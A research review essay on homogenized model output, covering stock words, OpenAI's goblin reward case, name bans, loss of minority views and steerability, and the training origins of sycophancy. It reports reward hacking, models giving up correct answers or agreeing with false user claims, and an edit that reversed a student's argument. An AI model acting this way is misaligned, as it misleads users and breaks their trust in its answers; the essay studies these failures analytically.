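The overused words change over time. In *SlopBench*, Roongta, Gaddipati and Huynh (2026) gave 18 recent models 112 everyday writing tasks, such as emails and social posts. For the median model, "delve" and "tapestry", which earlier chatbots notoriously overused, were no more common than in human text. Em dashes were far more common, at 1.5 to 16.5 per 1,000 words depending on the model, compared with at most 0.04 in the human collections. Some of that gap exists because the human collections consist of old emails, blogs, tweets and chat messages, whose writers seldom typed em dashes. Comparing the models with novels would have given a smaller ratio.

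Every model also used a more varied vocabulary than the human texts in every kind of writing tested. Roongta and colleagues at the start-up Slashy had planned to count low variety as a sign of bad machine prose but had to drop the measure. A text with a varied vocabulary can still share its opening, names and best image with many other texts.

### A reward for goblins

OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) describes a case in which a developer could inspect the rewards directly. After the launch of GPT-5.1, the word "goblin" became 175% more frequent in ChatGPT's responses. The "Nerdy" personality, which users could choose, produced 2.5% of responses but 66.7% of the uses of the word, roughly 80 times as many per response as in all other responses.

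The habit of mentioning goblins came from a reward meant to encourage the Nerdy personality. In 76.2% of the datasets OpenAI checked, this reward tended to score answers containing "goblin" or "gremlin" above other answers to the same problem. The habit also spread to answers without the Nerdy instruction. OpenAI then found many mentions of goblins in the supervised fine-tuning data for GPT-5.5, and it describes how a model's own outputs can carry such a habit into later training. GPT-5.5 mentioned goblins more often than its predecessor, even though it never offered the Nerdy personality.

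This stock phrase is an over-optimization failure. The score for playful style rewarded mentions of goblins, an easy way to seem playful, so training made them more frequent. Averaging cannot explain the habit, because people seldom mention goblins in technical explanations. The case also shows how rewards and sharpened examples can work together, with the reward creating a habit that becomes permanent when the outputs are reused as examples.

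OpenAI does not state whether a model or a simpler program gave the reward, so the case supports rewards in general as the explanation more than it supports AI judges. AI judges could be a cause for Olmo, since GPT-4.1 judged almost half of its preference pairs. Nobody has shown that GPT-4.1 prefers stories about Elara. A simple test would be to have it judge pairs of stories that differ only in the character's name.

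AI judges sometimes favor different things than human judges do. *How LLMs Distort Our Written Language* (Abdulhai, White and colleagues, 2026) compared human and machine-written peer reviews of about 9,000 papers submitted to a machine learning conference. The machine-written reviews were 136% more likely to comment on reproducibility, and they mentioned clarity less often. If a judge with such preferences supplied the rewards in training, it could shape what a model writes. But reviewing a paper is a different task from scoring a chatbot's answer, and there is no direct evidence linking AI judges to the lighthouse stories.

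### Why different models give the same answer

In *Artificial Hivemind*, Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025) looked for repetition across models from different developers. They gave 25 models 100 open-ended requests from real users and collected 50 answers per request from each model. They compared the answers using embeddings, lists of numbers that represent a text's meaning, on a scale where identical texts score 1. In 79% of cases, one model's answers to the same request had an average similarity above 0.8. Average similarity between different models ranged from 0.71 to 0.82. Two of Alibaba's Qwen models produced the same motto for a self-help page, word for word.

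Jiang and colleagues compared these scores with those for answers to unrelated requests, which were between 0.1 and 0.2. They note that the comparison is not a matched one, and any two sensible answers to the same question will be more alike than that. Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026), in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, measured pairs of answers that responded to the same request with different ideas, such as time as a river and time as a thief. The median similarity of these pairs was 0.70 to 0.72, and 20% to 32% scored above 0.8. In the original data, pairs of answers to the same request passed 0.8 two to three times as often. The convergence is therefore real but considerably weaker than the raw scores suggest.

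*Artificial Hivemind*'s best-known example asks models for a metaphor about time, and most answers compare it to a river. Schaeffer and colleagues labelled the answers of 43 of the original models and found a river in 90.2% and weaving in only 3.3%. The answers had seemed to form two groups, rivers and weavers, but there was one dominant idea and many rare ones. Schaeffer and colleagues also sampled 15 newer models, and 80.5% of those answers used a river. Time was among the least varied of the 12 topics they tried.

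Unlike Elias, the river is an old and common image, so models might use it often because people do. Testing this would require knowing how often people choose a river when asked for a metaphor about time. Schaeffer and colleagues tried to collect human answers online but suspected that language models had written most of the submissions. Sampling settings also have a small effect. Both groups of researchers cut off the least likely tokens at each step (the last 10% of the probability), which removes some rare metaphors from the counts.

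Jiang and colleagues suggest that separate companies' models produce similar text because they share training data or were trained on text from other models. Olmo's data makes the second explanation plausible. Three quarters of its post-training stories derive from WildChat, a collection of real conversations with ChatGPT, so Olmo probably learned much of its storytelling from another model. If sharpening or a reward creates a habit in one company's model, the habit could spread this way to models whose developers never rewarded it.

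### Banning the names

If particular words were the problem, a developer could simply forbid them. Mozo Quesada, Gálvez Rojas and López Valverde (2026), in *Character-Name Concentration in LLM Fiction*, tried this with 20 models and 44,782 stories in four languages. Their measure is the probability that two characters picked at random from a model's stories have the same name:

$$SR = \frac{\sum_i c_i (c_i - 1)}{N(N-1)}$$

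Here N is the number of named characters and cᵢ is the number with name i. The probability averaged 7.3%. In English, Spanish and German, none of the five most frequent names in the stories was among the five most popular in the birth register. In French, Leo was the most common name in both, but it accounted for 16.6% of characters and only 0.7% of births.

The researchers then listed each model's 20 most frequent names in the prompt and told it not to use them. The old names nearly vanished, and new ones partly replaced them. Gemma named 44 characters Hemlock. A version of Gemma that Paech and colleagues had trained to avoid stock phrases began using the name Fitzwilliam. The contribution of new names to the probability of a match rose to 1.4 percentage points, more than under any other method tested.

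Mozo Quesada and colleagues compare this to squeezing a balloon, which fits the names but somewhat overstates the failure, because the overall probability of a match still fell from 7.3% to about 1.6%. If each name had been half as likely as the one above it, banning the top 20 would have left the concentration unchanged, so the distribution below the favourites must be flatter than that. The exception was Llama 3.3, which seldom named its characters until it received a list of forbidden names. It then called 78 characters Zorvath, and its probability of a match rose from 2.8% to 8.1%.

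The ban also made names less natural. In English stories, the share of characters whose names appear in the birth register fell from 52% to 20%. A vaguer instruction to avoid clichéd names had no significant effect on repetition, but asking for several sets of names with their probabilities, a form of verbalized sampling, removed 89% of it. The main comparison required each story to include five given images in a fixed order, so the exact figures may not carry over to free writing. Still, repetition partly returned under new names, which fits a sharpened distribution better than a bias toward particular words, because removing the top options from such a distribution makes the next ones the most likely.

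### Human writing after a model has edited it

When people use models to edit their writing, these habits may carry over into it. Sourati and colleagues took 1,000 Reddit stories and 1,000 computer science abstracts from before ChatGPT and asked three models that are now old, GPT-3.5, Llama 3 70B and Gemini Pro, to polish them. They scored the complexity of each text and measured how much the scores varied from text to text. Where the variance fell by a statistically significant amount, it fell by 21% to 50%. It rose by 23% when Llama corrected the grammar of abstracts, but that change was not significant.

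The same researchers found that variance in published writing fell after ChatGPT's release. The fall is weak evidence on its own, because the decline in research abstracts had begun earlier. Lower variance by itself also does not favour any of the three explanations, because texts rewritten by one model will resemble one another whether the model moves them towards the human average or somewhere else.

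The direction of the movement can distinguish between these possibilities. Abdulhai and colleagues used 86 student essays from 2021 about self-driving cars, each with an expert's comments and the student's own revision. They gave the drafts and comments to three models and mapped the embeddings of all the versions in two dimensions. The students' revisions were small and went in different directions. The models' revisions were larger and moved the essays in a common direction, into a region no human essay occupied. Averaging would have moved the essays towards the middle of the human ones.

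A two-dimensional map discards much of the information in an embedding, and 86 student essays cover only a small part of human writing. Professional opinion columns might well lie in the region that looked empty. The models also made the essays more formal, using 40% to 60% fewer pronouns when given a general request for revision, and this would move student prose towards professional prose. The map is good evidence that the models don't write like an average of these students, but weaker evidence that they don't write like an average of all writers.

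The two studies also seem to disagree about whether rewriting preserves meaning. Sourati and colleagues report that it did, because 87% of the rewritten texts had a similarity above 0.95 to their originals. Abdulhai and colleagues found changes to the argument even when they asked only for grammar corrections. In one example, a student wrote that the benefits of self-driving cars did not outweigh the drawbacks, and Claude Haiku changed this to say that the drawbacks did not outweigh the benefits. A text with such a reversal could easily still get a high similarity score, since nearly all the words stay the same.

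Abdulhai and colleagues also ran a trial in which 100 people wrote essays on whether money leads to happiness, 55 of them with access to GPT-4o mini. Among those who let the model write much of the text, the share of neutral essays was 68.9% higher than in the control group. This increase is relative, so a share of 20% would become about 34%. The comparison is not fully randomized, because people chose how heavily to use the model, and those with weak opinions may have relied on it more. Another model, GPT-4o, was used to classify essays as neutral.

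Heavy users rated their essays as less creative and less in their own voice than the control group did, but they were about as satisfied with them. If people who rate answers for training feel the same way, a developer will see little sign in their ratings that a model is replacing its users' voices with its own.

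## Consensus answers and the loss of minority views

Whether giving the majority's answer to a disputed question counts as a failure depends on how the model is supposed to represent minority views. *A Roadmap to Pluralistic Alignment* (Sorensen, Moore et al., 2024) defines three standards. Overton pluralism, named after the Overton window (the range of views a society treats as acceptable), requires a model to present all the reasonable answers, either in separate replies or combined in one. Steerable pluralism requires a model to adopt a particular perspective faithfully when asked. Distributional pluralism requires a model's answers to match those of a chosen population, so a view held by 10% of that population should appear in about 10% of the answers.

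### Should voting be compulsory?

Suppose 60% of a population oppose compulsory voting, 30% support it, and 10% would require it only in national elections. A model that always writes a fair summary of the three positions meets the Overton standard but fails the distributional one, because none of its answers takes a position. If it also writes a summary when asked for a speech in favour, it isn't steerable either. A model that gives the three answers 60%, 30% and 10% of the time meets the distributional standard, although each user sees only one view. A model that answers against compulsory voting by default, but argues well for it on request, is steerable and fails the other two standards.

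The correct proportions also depend on the population. *Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models* (2026) separates how a model should respond to disagreement from whose judgements define success. Those judgements could come from a whole population, a country or a subgroup. Australians, who have had compulsory voting in federal elections since 1924, would probably answer a question about compulsory voting differently from Americans.

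*A Practical Definition of Political Neutrality for AI* (Stray, 2025) proposes that as many people as possible on each side should say an answer fairly includes their perspective, and that the percentage should be the same on each side. An answer that satisfied 80% of the supporters of compulsory voting and 50% of its opponents would not meet this standard. Each side's share of the population doesn't matter, so a small side has as much weight as a large one, though someone still has to decide which views count as sides.

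Sorensen and colleagues suggest that RLHF may even push models towards the Overton standard, to the extent that users like answers that meet it. *Reflections and New Directions for Human-Centered Large Language Models* (2026) notes that long conversational answers usually mention a few perspectives. A model that gives every user the same balanced summary is repetitive but has not necessarily lost any views.

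### Asking a model to take the other side

Steerability is especially important in practice because users may still be able to get a view that a model never volunteers by asking for it. Dierking, Shapira and Boehmer (2026), in *What Is Lost in Post-Training?*, tested whether training a model to favour one view also makes it worse at expressing the opposite view on request. They used CDEval, a set of 2,953 questions about everyday decisions, each with two reasonable answers that reflect opposite ends of a cultural value. For instance, a question about travel offers a choice between a fixed schedule and a loose one, which reflects how comfortable someone is with uncertainty.

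For each of six values, the researchers trained one copy of a model towards each end, twelve in all, and tested the copies on questions held out of training. They used supervised fine-tuning on Llama-3.1, Gemma-4 and GPT-4.1 mini, and also applied RLHF to Llama-3.1 and DPO to GPT-4.1 mini.

Default collapse is the share of questions on which the model favours the trained answer when the prompt mentions no perspective. A question counts as steerable only if the model favours the requested answer both when instructed towards one end of the value and when instructed towards the other, so a model that ignores instructions scores zero. Recognition also requires the model to favour the correct answer for both ends, but each prompt describes one end and asks which answer expresses it.

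The table shows results for Llama-3.1 with supervised fine-tuning, in percent of questions. The political questions come from Pew surveys, and on each one, very liberal Democrats and very conservative Republicans had opposing majorities of more than 65%. The default starts at 50% because the results are averaged over training in both directions. The last column shows results after a further round of training on recognition questions alone.

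| Measure | Before | After one-sided training | After recognition training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyday values: default collapse | 50 | 100 | 90 |
| Everyday values: steerability | 88 | 0.9 | 95 |
| Everyday values: recognition | 76 | 11 | 94 |
| Politics: default collapse | 50 | 93 | 90 |
| Politics: steerability | 46 | 31 | 66 |
| Politics: recognition | 13 | 33 | 64 |

On everyday values, steerability almost disappeared, even for questions about work and family, which the researchers had left out of training. The default answers shifted almost completely early in the first of three passes through the data, but steerability kept falling long after that, from 27% after 48 updates to 0.7% after 1,314. The later updates did little for the answers the training was meant to produce and destroyed a useful ability, so this is a reasonable example of over-optimization, although supervised fine-tuning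 involves no reward model.

The 0.9% figure exaggerates the loss in ordinary use, because it comes from multiple-choice questions. Dierking and colleagues also had the models answer in their own words, and another model rated each answer from 1 to 7, with 4 as neutral and 7 as full agreement with the requested view. When the instruction went against the trained view, Llama's average fell from 6.28 to 5.12, so it leaned about half as far towards the requested view but still argued for it. GPT-4.1 mini remained easy to steer in free text until late in its training.

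The paper attributes most of the multiple-choice failures to the model's inability to tell which answer fits the requested view, rather than to a refusal to give it. This interpretation is doubtful. Random guessing would pass about 25% of the recognition questions, and Llama passed only 11%, which suggests that it often chose its trained answer whichever view the question described. That looks more like a habit than lost knowledge, and a small number of updates on recognition questions reversed it. However, the researchers warn that the recognition and steering prompts have similar wording, so practice on one may have carried over to the other. The political results also weaken the link between recognition and steering. Before training, Llama followed instructions on 46% of those questions but passed the recognition test on only 13%, and the two measures then moved in opposite directions.

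A model can also remain steerable after its default has collapsed. After DPO training, GPT-4.1 mini's default collapsed almost completely at every penalty strength, but its steerability stayed above 80% at β = 2 and fell below 25% at β = 0.05. (The paper lists the inverse of β.) For Llama with RLHF, however, the free-text scores for following instructions were lowest under fairly strong penalties, at 4.31 for β = 0.1 compared with 5.38 for β = 0.001. Longer training reduced these scores more reliably than a weaker penalty did.

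The RLHF measurements are less trustworthy than the others. At β = 0.1, the trained models put only 13% of their probability on the two answer letters, so they were often unlikely to write even the letter they favoured. At the weakest penalties, about a third of the free-text answers were malformed. Each setting had only one training run. GPT-4 wrote the CDEval questions, and people then reviewed them.

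These experiments pushed a single value in one direction, whereas commercial post-training combines many aims. The results show that such pressure can reduce steerability, but they do not measure how much a released chatbot has lost. Dierking and colleagues cite a broader comparison by Sorensen and others, who found released instruction-tuned models less steerable than their base models across many tasks.

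### Simulated people agree too much

Surveys offer a direct test of the distributional standard. *Speak vs. Know* (2026) recounts that Santurkar and colleagues compared models with Pew survey data in 2023 and found that the models over-represented some demographic groups and under-represented others. Later researchers gave models personas with a specified age, race and place of residence, for example, and found that this narrowed the gaps but did not close them.

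*Can LLM-Simulated Respondents Pre-Test Survey Questions?* (2026) registered its hypotheses in advance and compared simulated answers with those of real respondents. The simulation ranked 22 questions by their average answer quite well, with a rank correlation of 0.71. But simulated respondents agreed with each other more than people did. Training on an earlier wave of the survey helped the model predict which questions would divide people most, though it still underestimated the amount of disagreement.

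The simulation also got the direction of group differences right on three of the four characteristics tested, but it made some large errors on individual questions. It predicted almost no difference between city and county residents in how long they kept their windows open, but city residents kept them open 0.41 standard deviations longer. It also predicted that Black respondents would keep their windows open for 0.41 standard deviations less time than White respondents. The actual difference was 0.11 standard deviations in the other direction, possibly because of access to air conditioning.

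A model can get an average right while erasing the disagreement within each group. Suppose two groups are the same size, and 60% of the first and 40% of the second support compulsory voting. If a model gives every persona its group's majority answer, support becomes 100% in the first group and 0% in the second. Overall support is still 50%, but nobody disagrees with their own group, and the gap between the groups has grown from 20 to 100 percentage points. This most affects minorities within groups, such as conservative members of a mostly liberal group.

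Other studies have found both parts of this pattern. *Latent-Predisposition Personas for Heterogeneous and Reliable LLM Survey Simulation* (2026) reviews them and calls it a consistent finding that simulated samples vary too little and flatten or caricature groups. It also reports that simulated philosophers' answers to different questions correlate too strongly, and that a Gaussian copula, a purely statistical method, matched the best language models at simulating respondents. According to the review in *Do LLMs Reproduce the Age Gap in Loneliness?* (2026), the simulated associations between people's characteristics and their answers sometimes have the wrong sign.

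Averages are more dependable. *Probable but Not Valid* (2026) summarizes earlier work in which simulations predicted the effects of survey experiments about as well as human forecasters did. Part of the error in survey answers comes from how researchers ask the questions. *When Synthetic Users Fail* (2026) cites evidence that the order and labels of the answer options change what models choose, so one set of answers does not directly measure a model's opinions.

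The same review found that models can describe a group's disagreement better than they can simulate it, which resembles Jang and colleagues' finding about 70-to-30 choices. Some of the missing variety must therefore still be in the model, but the surveys do not show what suppressed it. *Answering the persona, not the person* (2026) also found reduced variance, but cautions that neither its own results nor earlier reports of near-identical answers from GPT-3.5 establish that RLHF was the cause.

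### Four causes of a missing view

A view may be missing from a model's answers because few people wrote it down. A base model sampled at temperature 1 should express such a view rarely, in proportion to its share of the training text. That share can differ from the share of the public who hold the view, because some people write a lot online and others write nothing. A view that 30% of the public hold could make up only 3% of the relevant text.

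Raters may also disagree, and an ordinary reward model gives each answer a single score for everyone. *Whose Alignment?* (2026) argues that RLHF on pooled preferences may therefore encode a consensus value system. The consensus need not be what most people think. Suppose 40% of raters most like an answer for compulsory voting, 40% most like an answer against it, and 20% most like a balanced summary. If partisans on both sides prefer the summary to the opposing view, it wins 60% of its comparisons with either partisan answer. If the reference model gives all three answers equally often, the exact solution at β = 0.1 gives the summary 97% of the time, although 80% of raters prefer a different answer.

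In that example, pooling makes the summary the winner, and optimization then amplifies a modest win. Dierking and colleagues' experiments with simulated disagreement help separate the two effects. They reversed the preferred answer on a random 25% of the training questions, and reward models trained on the result still favoured the majority's end of the value on at least 92% of the training questions. Each question had only one label, so the reward models could not distinguish a consistent minority from labelling errors.

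With a very weak penalty (β = 0.001), default collapse was 93%, about the same as the 92% with unanimous labels. With the same reward models and β = 0.2, it was only 58%. The minority view had therefore largely disappeared from the scores before reinforcement learning began, but the penalty determined whether it also disappeared from the model's answers. When the researchers reversed 45% of the labels, default collapse at β = 0.001 was 70%, so a minority had to be nearly as large as the majority for much of its view to survive.

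They also propose a remedy for amplification that leaves the reward alone. A developer chooses a target mix of perspectives, q, and adds a second penalty, of strength λ, for departing from it. If ordinary RLHF would express perspective s with probability p(s), the new optimum is

$$p^*(s) \propto p(s)^{\beta/(\beta+\lambda)}\; q(s)^{\lambda/(\beta+\lambda)}$$

Suppose RLHF would give a minority view 1% of the time and the target is 30%. The view appears about 6% of the time with λ equal to β, and about 23% with λ equal to nine times β. Within each perspective, the method keeps the answers that RLHF would have favoured. In preliminary tests on an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, a practical version moved the mix of views on one value closer to its target while the model learned to favour a rewarded view on another value. Someone still has to choose the target mix, since optimization can't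 determine it.

A developer may also want the model to be neutral. OpenAI's Model Spec describes how the company's models should behave. *On OpenAI's Model Spec 2.0*, by the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz, lists the rules in the February 2025 version, which included assuming an objective point of view and presenting perspectives from any point of an opinion spectrum. Both were defaults that users could override. The October 2025 version, *Model Spec* (2025), mentions a neutral political stance when explaining why OpenAI writes such defaults down, and acknowledges that production models did not yet fully follow the document.

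The current version of OpenAI's Model Spec dates from 29 October 2026. In *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*, OpenAI organizes the guidance around five values. One is human agency, which means strengthening people's ability to understand, choose and act for themselves, according to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026). Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, compared the versions and judged the new one similar to the old in philosophy and practice, so the preference for neutral defaults has probably survived. In 2025, OpenAI asked about 1,000 people in 19 countries to review model behaviour on value-laden questions, then adopted some of the changes their answers suggested and rejected others.

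A policy of neutrality and the averaging of ratings can produce the same balanced summary, so readers cannot tell from the text of an answer which was responsible. The table lists some evidence that would distinguish them.

| Cause | What one would expect to find | What should bring the view back |
|---|---|---|
| Rare in the training text | The base model seldom expresses the view at temperature 1 | More text by people who hold it |
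| Averaged ratings | The reward model scores the view low, though some raters prefer it | Separate reward models for groups of raters |
| Amplification | The view becomes rarer as β falls, with the same reward model | A larger β or a target mix |
| Neutrality policy | The model summarizes both sides on topics the policy covers | A direct request for one side |

Asking a chatbot to argue one side is the easiest of these tests for an outsider, because it requires no access to the training. If the chatbot argues well for compulsory voting as soon as someone asks, a neutral default is a plausible explanation. If it keeps returning to the opposite view, a policy like OpenAI's cannot explain that, because the user has overridden the default. A successful request doesn't rule out the other causes, because Llama could still argue for the disfavoured side after training with no neutrality policy.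 A balanced default also has effects of its own, as in Abdulhai and colleagues' trial, where people who relied heavily on a model more often wrote neutral essays.

### When the consensus is right

On factual questions, minority views are often in the minority because they are wrong. This is usually a good reason to prefer the consensus, and a majority vote can be more accurate than the individual voters. If the evidence makes an answer 95% likely, a model should give that answer to everyone and mention the remaining doubt if it matters, rather than give the opposite answer to one user in 20 to match the views of some population. Distributional pluralism is therefore a poor standard for facts, and Sorensen and colleagues' Overton standard covers only reasonable answers.

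On contested questions of value, wider support for one side is not evidence that the other is mistaken. Many questions involve both facts and values. In a debate about compulsory voting, for example, the effect on turnout is a factual matter, and a model should report what the research has found. But whether a state may fine people for not voting depends on how one weighs civic duty against personal freedom, and a model that gives only the majority's answer leaves out something a user could reasonably want.

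The hardest cases are minority scientific views that later prove correct. In the early 1980s, most doctors blamed stomach ulcers on stress and acid, while Barry Marshall and Robin Warren argued that a bacterium caused most of them. They won a Nobel Prize for this in 2005. A language model trained on the medical literature of 1983 would have given stress and acid as the cause nearly every time, and sharpening would have removed the remaining answers. But people remember Marshall and Warren because they were right. If one dissenting hypothesis in 50 proves correct, a model that always gave the dissenting answer would be wrong the other 49 times.

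A good answer in 1983 would have given the prevailing explanation, then described the bacterial hypothesis and the evidence for it. If a researcher had asked for the best case against the consensus, a good answer would have provided it. CDEval does not test this form of steerability, because both answers to its questions are reasonable by design. In such cases, a model should respond to evidence and not only to how often people repeat a claim. Researchers could test this by showing a model new data that favours an unpopular hypothesis and checking whether its stated confidence in that hypothesis changes by a sensible amount.

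## Sycophancy as imitation or as learned approval-seeking

Testing a model with a user's rare false belief can help distinguish a bias towards typical answers from a bias towards approval. Suppose a user writes that Perth is the capital of Australia. The capital is Canberra, the most common wrong answer is Sydney, and hardly anyone thinks it is Perth. A model biased towards typical answers would reply Canberra or, at worst, Sydney, while a model biased towards approval would agree on Perth. A common misconception is a poorer test, because either model might say "Sydney" to a user who believes Sydney is the capital.

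### What counts as sycophancy

Sycophancy, in the broad sense of telling users what they want to hear, is hard to test directly. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia, 2026) uses a narrower measure that suits experiments: how often a model endorses a false belief that the user's message conveys.

A model can be polite without being sycophantic, since it can thank the user for the question and still say that Canberra is Australia's capital. The distinction is harder to make in personal advice. The ELEPHANT benchmark counts emotional validation and indirect guidance as signs of sycophancy, although a good friend might offer both. In *Sycophancy Claims about Language Models*, Batzner, Stocker and colleagues (2025) observe that the word "sycophancy" implies insincere flattery for personal gain, and that researchers measure it without asking how people perceive the answers.

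A model should change its answer when a user gives it a good reason. A textbook citation is some evidence, even if the textbook turns out not to exist. The question "Are you sure?" provides almost none, so dropping a correct answer in response is hard to justify.

Sycophancy also differs from following the consensus. In *Decomposing Factual Sycophancy in Language Models*, De Marez, De Bruyne and Daelemans (2026) gave 56 open models two-option questions with an added sentence endorsing the wrong option. The models switched 47% of the time when a user claimed to be very sure, 17% when the user claimed to be very unsure, and 21% when the sentence cited a majority opinion. Models that sought consensus should have switched most often for the majority. But the models also switched 55% of the time for an expert's endorsement and 46% for a random person's, and a model has no obvious reason to want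 a stranger's approval. Some apparent approval-seeking is probably deference to any confident claim.

### Two accounts of where it comes from

On the imitation account, a model agrees with users because people in its training text often agree with each other. Someone who states an opinion in an online forum is likely to get a reply from a person who shares it. People who assert an answer are also right more often than chance, so a good predictor should give that answer some weight.

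In the Perth example, the typical belief is that Australia's capital is Canberra, but agreement could still be the typical reply to someone who says Perth. The example therefore distinguishes approval-seeking from consensus-seeking, but not from imitation of agreeable conversation.

On the reward account, raters and users score agreement highly, a reward model learns this preference, and optimization amplifies it. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (Wang, Tian and colleagues, 2026) therefore groups sycophancy with wordiness and excessive politeness, as surface features that can raise a score without improving the answer. If this account is right, sycophancy is an over-optimization failure, and models should show little of it before preference training.

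### The dispute over base models

In 2022, Perez and colleagues at Anthropic reported that base models were already sycophantic. One of their prompts introduced Alice, a language researcher who disagreed with the claim that most recent work on open-ended text generation was on the wrong track, and then asked the assistant whether it agreed with the claim. Large models strongly favoured Alice's answer, and this changed little with the amount of RLHF, including none. The researchers suggested that the base models had learned this behaviour from online discussions between people with similar views.

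The pseudonymous writer nostalgebraist found this surprising in *openai api base models are not sycophantic at any size* (2023), because the prompt gives a base model no reason to think that this particular assistant shares Alice's views. On the same kind of question, OpenAI's base models davinci and davinci-002 agreed with the user only about 54% of the time, where 50% would be neutral. Larger base models were no more sycophantic, but two of OpenAI's later instruction-tuned models were clearly sycophantic.

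Prompt format could in principle produce such a difference, because a base model's output depends on what kind of document it infers it is continuing. Suppose the document can only be a transcript of an assistant who agrees 95% of the time or a survey in which the answer matches the stated opinion half the time. If the format leads the model to assign a 10% probability to the transcript, it will agree about 55% of the time. At 80%, it will agree 86% of the time. Speaker labels such as "Human" and "Assistant" could easily shift the probability that much.

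Format probably does not explain this particular disagreement, though. A reader pointed out that Anthropic's prompts had ended with "I believe the best answer is". When nostalgebraist added this phrase, davinci's rate rose only from 53.7% to 56.7%, and davinci-002's fell slightly. Counting how often the agreeing answer was more probable, instead of averaging its probability, also changed little. The companies' training text may have differed, but nobody outside them can check.

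Yang, Zehr and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Blame The Preferences*, gave Perez and colleagues' questions to three newer, open base models, which sided with the user 71% to 72% of the time. Recent training text often includes conversations with assistants, and a base model can learn agreeableness by imitating them. Huang and Cai (2026), in *The Development of Sycophancy in Language Models*, found an example in the 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3. Within 2,000 steps of instruction data entering its base training, the effect of a user's opposing opinion on the model's answer rose from 24 to 59 percentage points.

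This explanation does not fit every model. The same measure stayed low throughout Apertus's base training, even though the training text included instruction-style sources. K2-Horizon yielded to users from its first published checkpoint.

Gupta, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *How Does Alignment Tuning Shape Representations of Sycophancy and Related Cue-Induced Biases*, reached nearly the opposite conclusion about base models. They tested seven kinds of misleading cue, including a user's suggested answer, and counted how often a model switched from the right answer to the suggested one. The Llama base model did so 11 times and its instruction-tuned version about 5,950 times. Three other families showed a similar gap, but Qwen's base model switched more often than its tuned one, perhaps because its pretraining data included text from instruction-tuned models. These are counts rather than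 rates, so they may overstate the difference if a base model handled the question format badly and had fewer right answers to abandon.

### Following a claim and giving in to an objection

Yao, Parihar and colleagues (2026), in *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models*, trace much of the disagreement to how researchers measure sycophancy. They ask a multiple-choice question with and without a sentence such as "I think the answer is B". The gap is the model's lead for its own answer â over the suggested answer x, and the push is the part of that lead that the sentence removes:

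$$\text{gap} = \log p(\hat a) - \log p(x), \qquad \text{push} = \text{gap}_{\text{before}} - \text{gap}_{\text{after}}$$

The model switches to the suggested answer x only if the push is at least as large as the original gap in log-probability. Suppose a base model gives its own answer 60% and the suggested one 20%, a gap of 1.1. A push of 1.5 makes it switch. A tuned model that gives them 98% and 1% has a gap of 4.6, so it keeps its answer even after a push of 3. The tuned model switches less often even though the user influences it twice as much.

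In 13 checkpoints from five model lineages, post-training made the typical lead between two and twenty times as large. Every base model already responded to suggestions and gave some sources more weight than others, such as a professor over a stranger who is nearly always wrong. Post-training mostly kept this ranking. This supports the imitation account, but a good deal of the effect needs no social explanation. The sentence "One of the listed options is B" endorses nothing, yet it had between a third and three quarters of the effect of the strongest suggestion.

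The result was different when the user objected after the model had answered. When the user replied "Are you sure? I don't think that's right", the base models mostly kept their correct answers. The post-trained models abandoned more than half of the answers they had held loosely and, depending on the model, 6% to 52% of those they had held most firmly. "I think the answer is X" changed 12% to 52% of the post-trained models' correct answers when it came with the question, and 61% to 100% when it came after the model had answered. The sentence contains the same evidence in both positions, so evidence cannot explain the increase.

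Huang and Cai reach a different conclusion about when this second behaviour appears. They followed 741 checkpoints from 30 lineages and found that most models gave in to objections even before post-training, which sometimes raised and sometimes lowered how much they gave in on average. The results probably differ because Huang and Cai wrote the model's first answer themselves, while Yao and colleagues tested answers that the models had picked, which is closer to ordinary use. A model has less reason to defend a verdict it would not have chosen. In one of Huang and Cai's items, the narrator bakes peanuts into cookies for a friend with a deadly nut allergy, and the researchers planted a verdict of "wrong" in some runs and "acceptable" in others.

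Post-training also determines which questions a model yields on under pressure. In Huang and Cai's data, a base model's pattern of yielding predicted very little of its released version's pattern beyond what the models' answers without pressure predicted. The pattern of the released model's own DPO checkpoint predicted most of it. Two models that yield at the same average rate, or even share the same base, can therefore yield on quite different questions.

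### Which stage adds the most

If learned approval-seeking were the main cause, preference training should account for most of the increase in sycophancy. Yang and colleagues measured three kinds of sycophancy at each training stage of three open models: giving up a correct answer to a mathematical or medical question under pressure, siding with the user's stated opinion, and the social sycophancy that ELEPHANT measures. The table gives the rates in percent.

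| Test | Model | Base | After SFT | After preference training | Final |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gives up a correct answer | SmolLM3 3B | 66 | 53 | 48 | 43 |
| | Olmo 3 7B | 78 | 61 | 64 | 68 |
| | Tulu 3 8B | 59 | 51 | 45 | 46 |
| Sides with the user's opinion | SmolLM3 3B | 71 | 92 | 92 | 92 |
| | Olmo 3 7B | 72 | 80 | 82 | 94 |
| | Tulu 3 8B | 72 | 85 | 92 | 94 |
| Social sycophancy | SmolLM3 3B | 41 | 77 | 74 | 75 |
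| | Olmo 3 7B | 53 | 84 | 88 | 87 |
| | Tulu 3 8B | 48 | 75 | 74 | 74 |

Preference training raised the rate in only four of the nine cases, by an average of 4.2 points. Social sycophancy rose mainly during supervised fine-tuning, which involves no reward. The largest late increase was in Olmo 3's agreement with opinions, which rose from 82% to 94% during RLVR, a stage that is supposed to reward checkable answers rather than pleasing ones.

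These results weaken the view that preference training always causes sycophancy, but they do not rule out rewards as a cause. Yang and colleagues note that developers used leading commercial models to write much of the supervised data, and those models had already gone through preference training. A small model may therefore be imitating sycophancy that another model learned from rewards.

The researchers also used the difference between a model's internal activations when it agrees with a user and when it does not to look for sycophancy in the training data. The four highest-scoring datasets in each family were all supervised. This evidence is less convincing because the high-scoring examples were full of words such as "glad" and "fun", so the method may have detected cheerfulness rather than sycophancy.

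A difference in test difficulty may explain why the table seems to contradict the earlier finding that Olmo 3's sycophantic agreement rose from 12% to 32% during DPO. *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization* uses short challenges to questions that every model in the study had answered correctly. Yang and colleagues use arguments that escalate to citations, and these overturned 61% of Olmo 3's answers even before DPO. A model could become much more likely to give in to mild pressure without changing much on the harder test.

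All three studies that tested how DPO affects Tulu 3's responses to objections found that it made the model slightly less likely to give in. The effect of preference training therefore depends on the preference data.

### What raters and users reward

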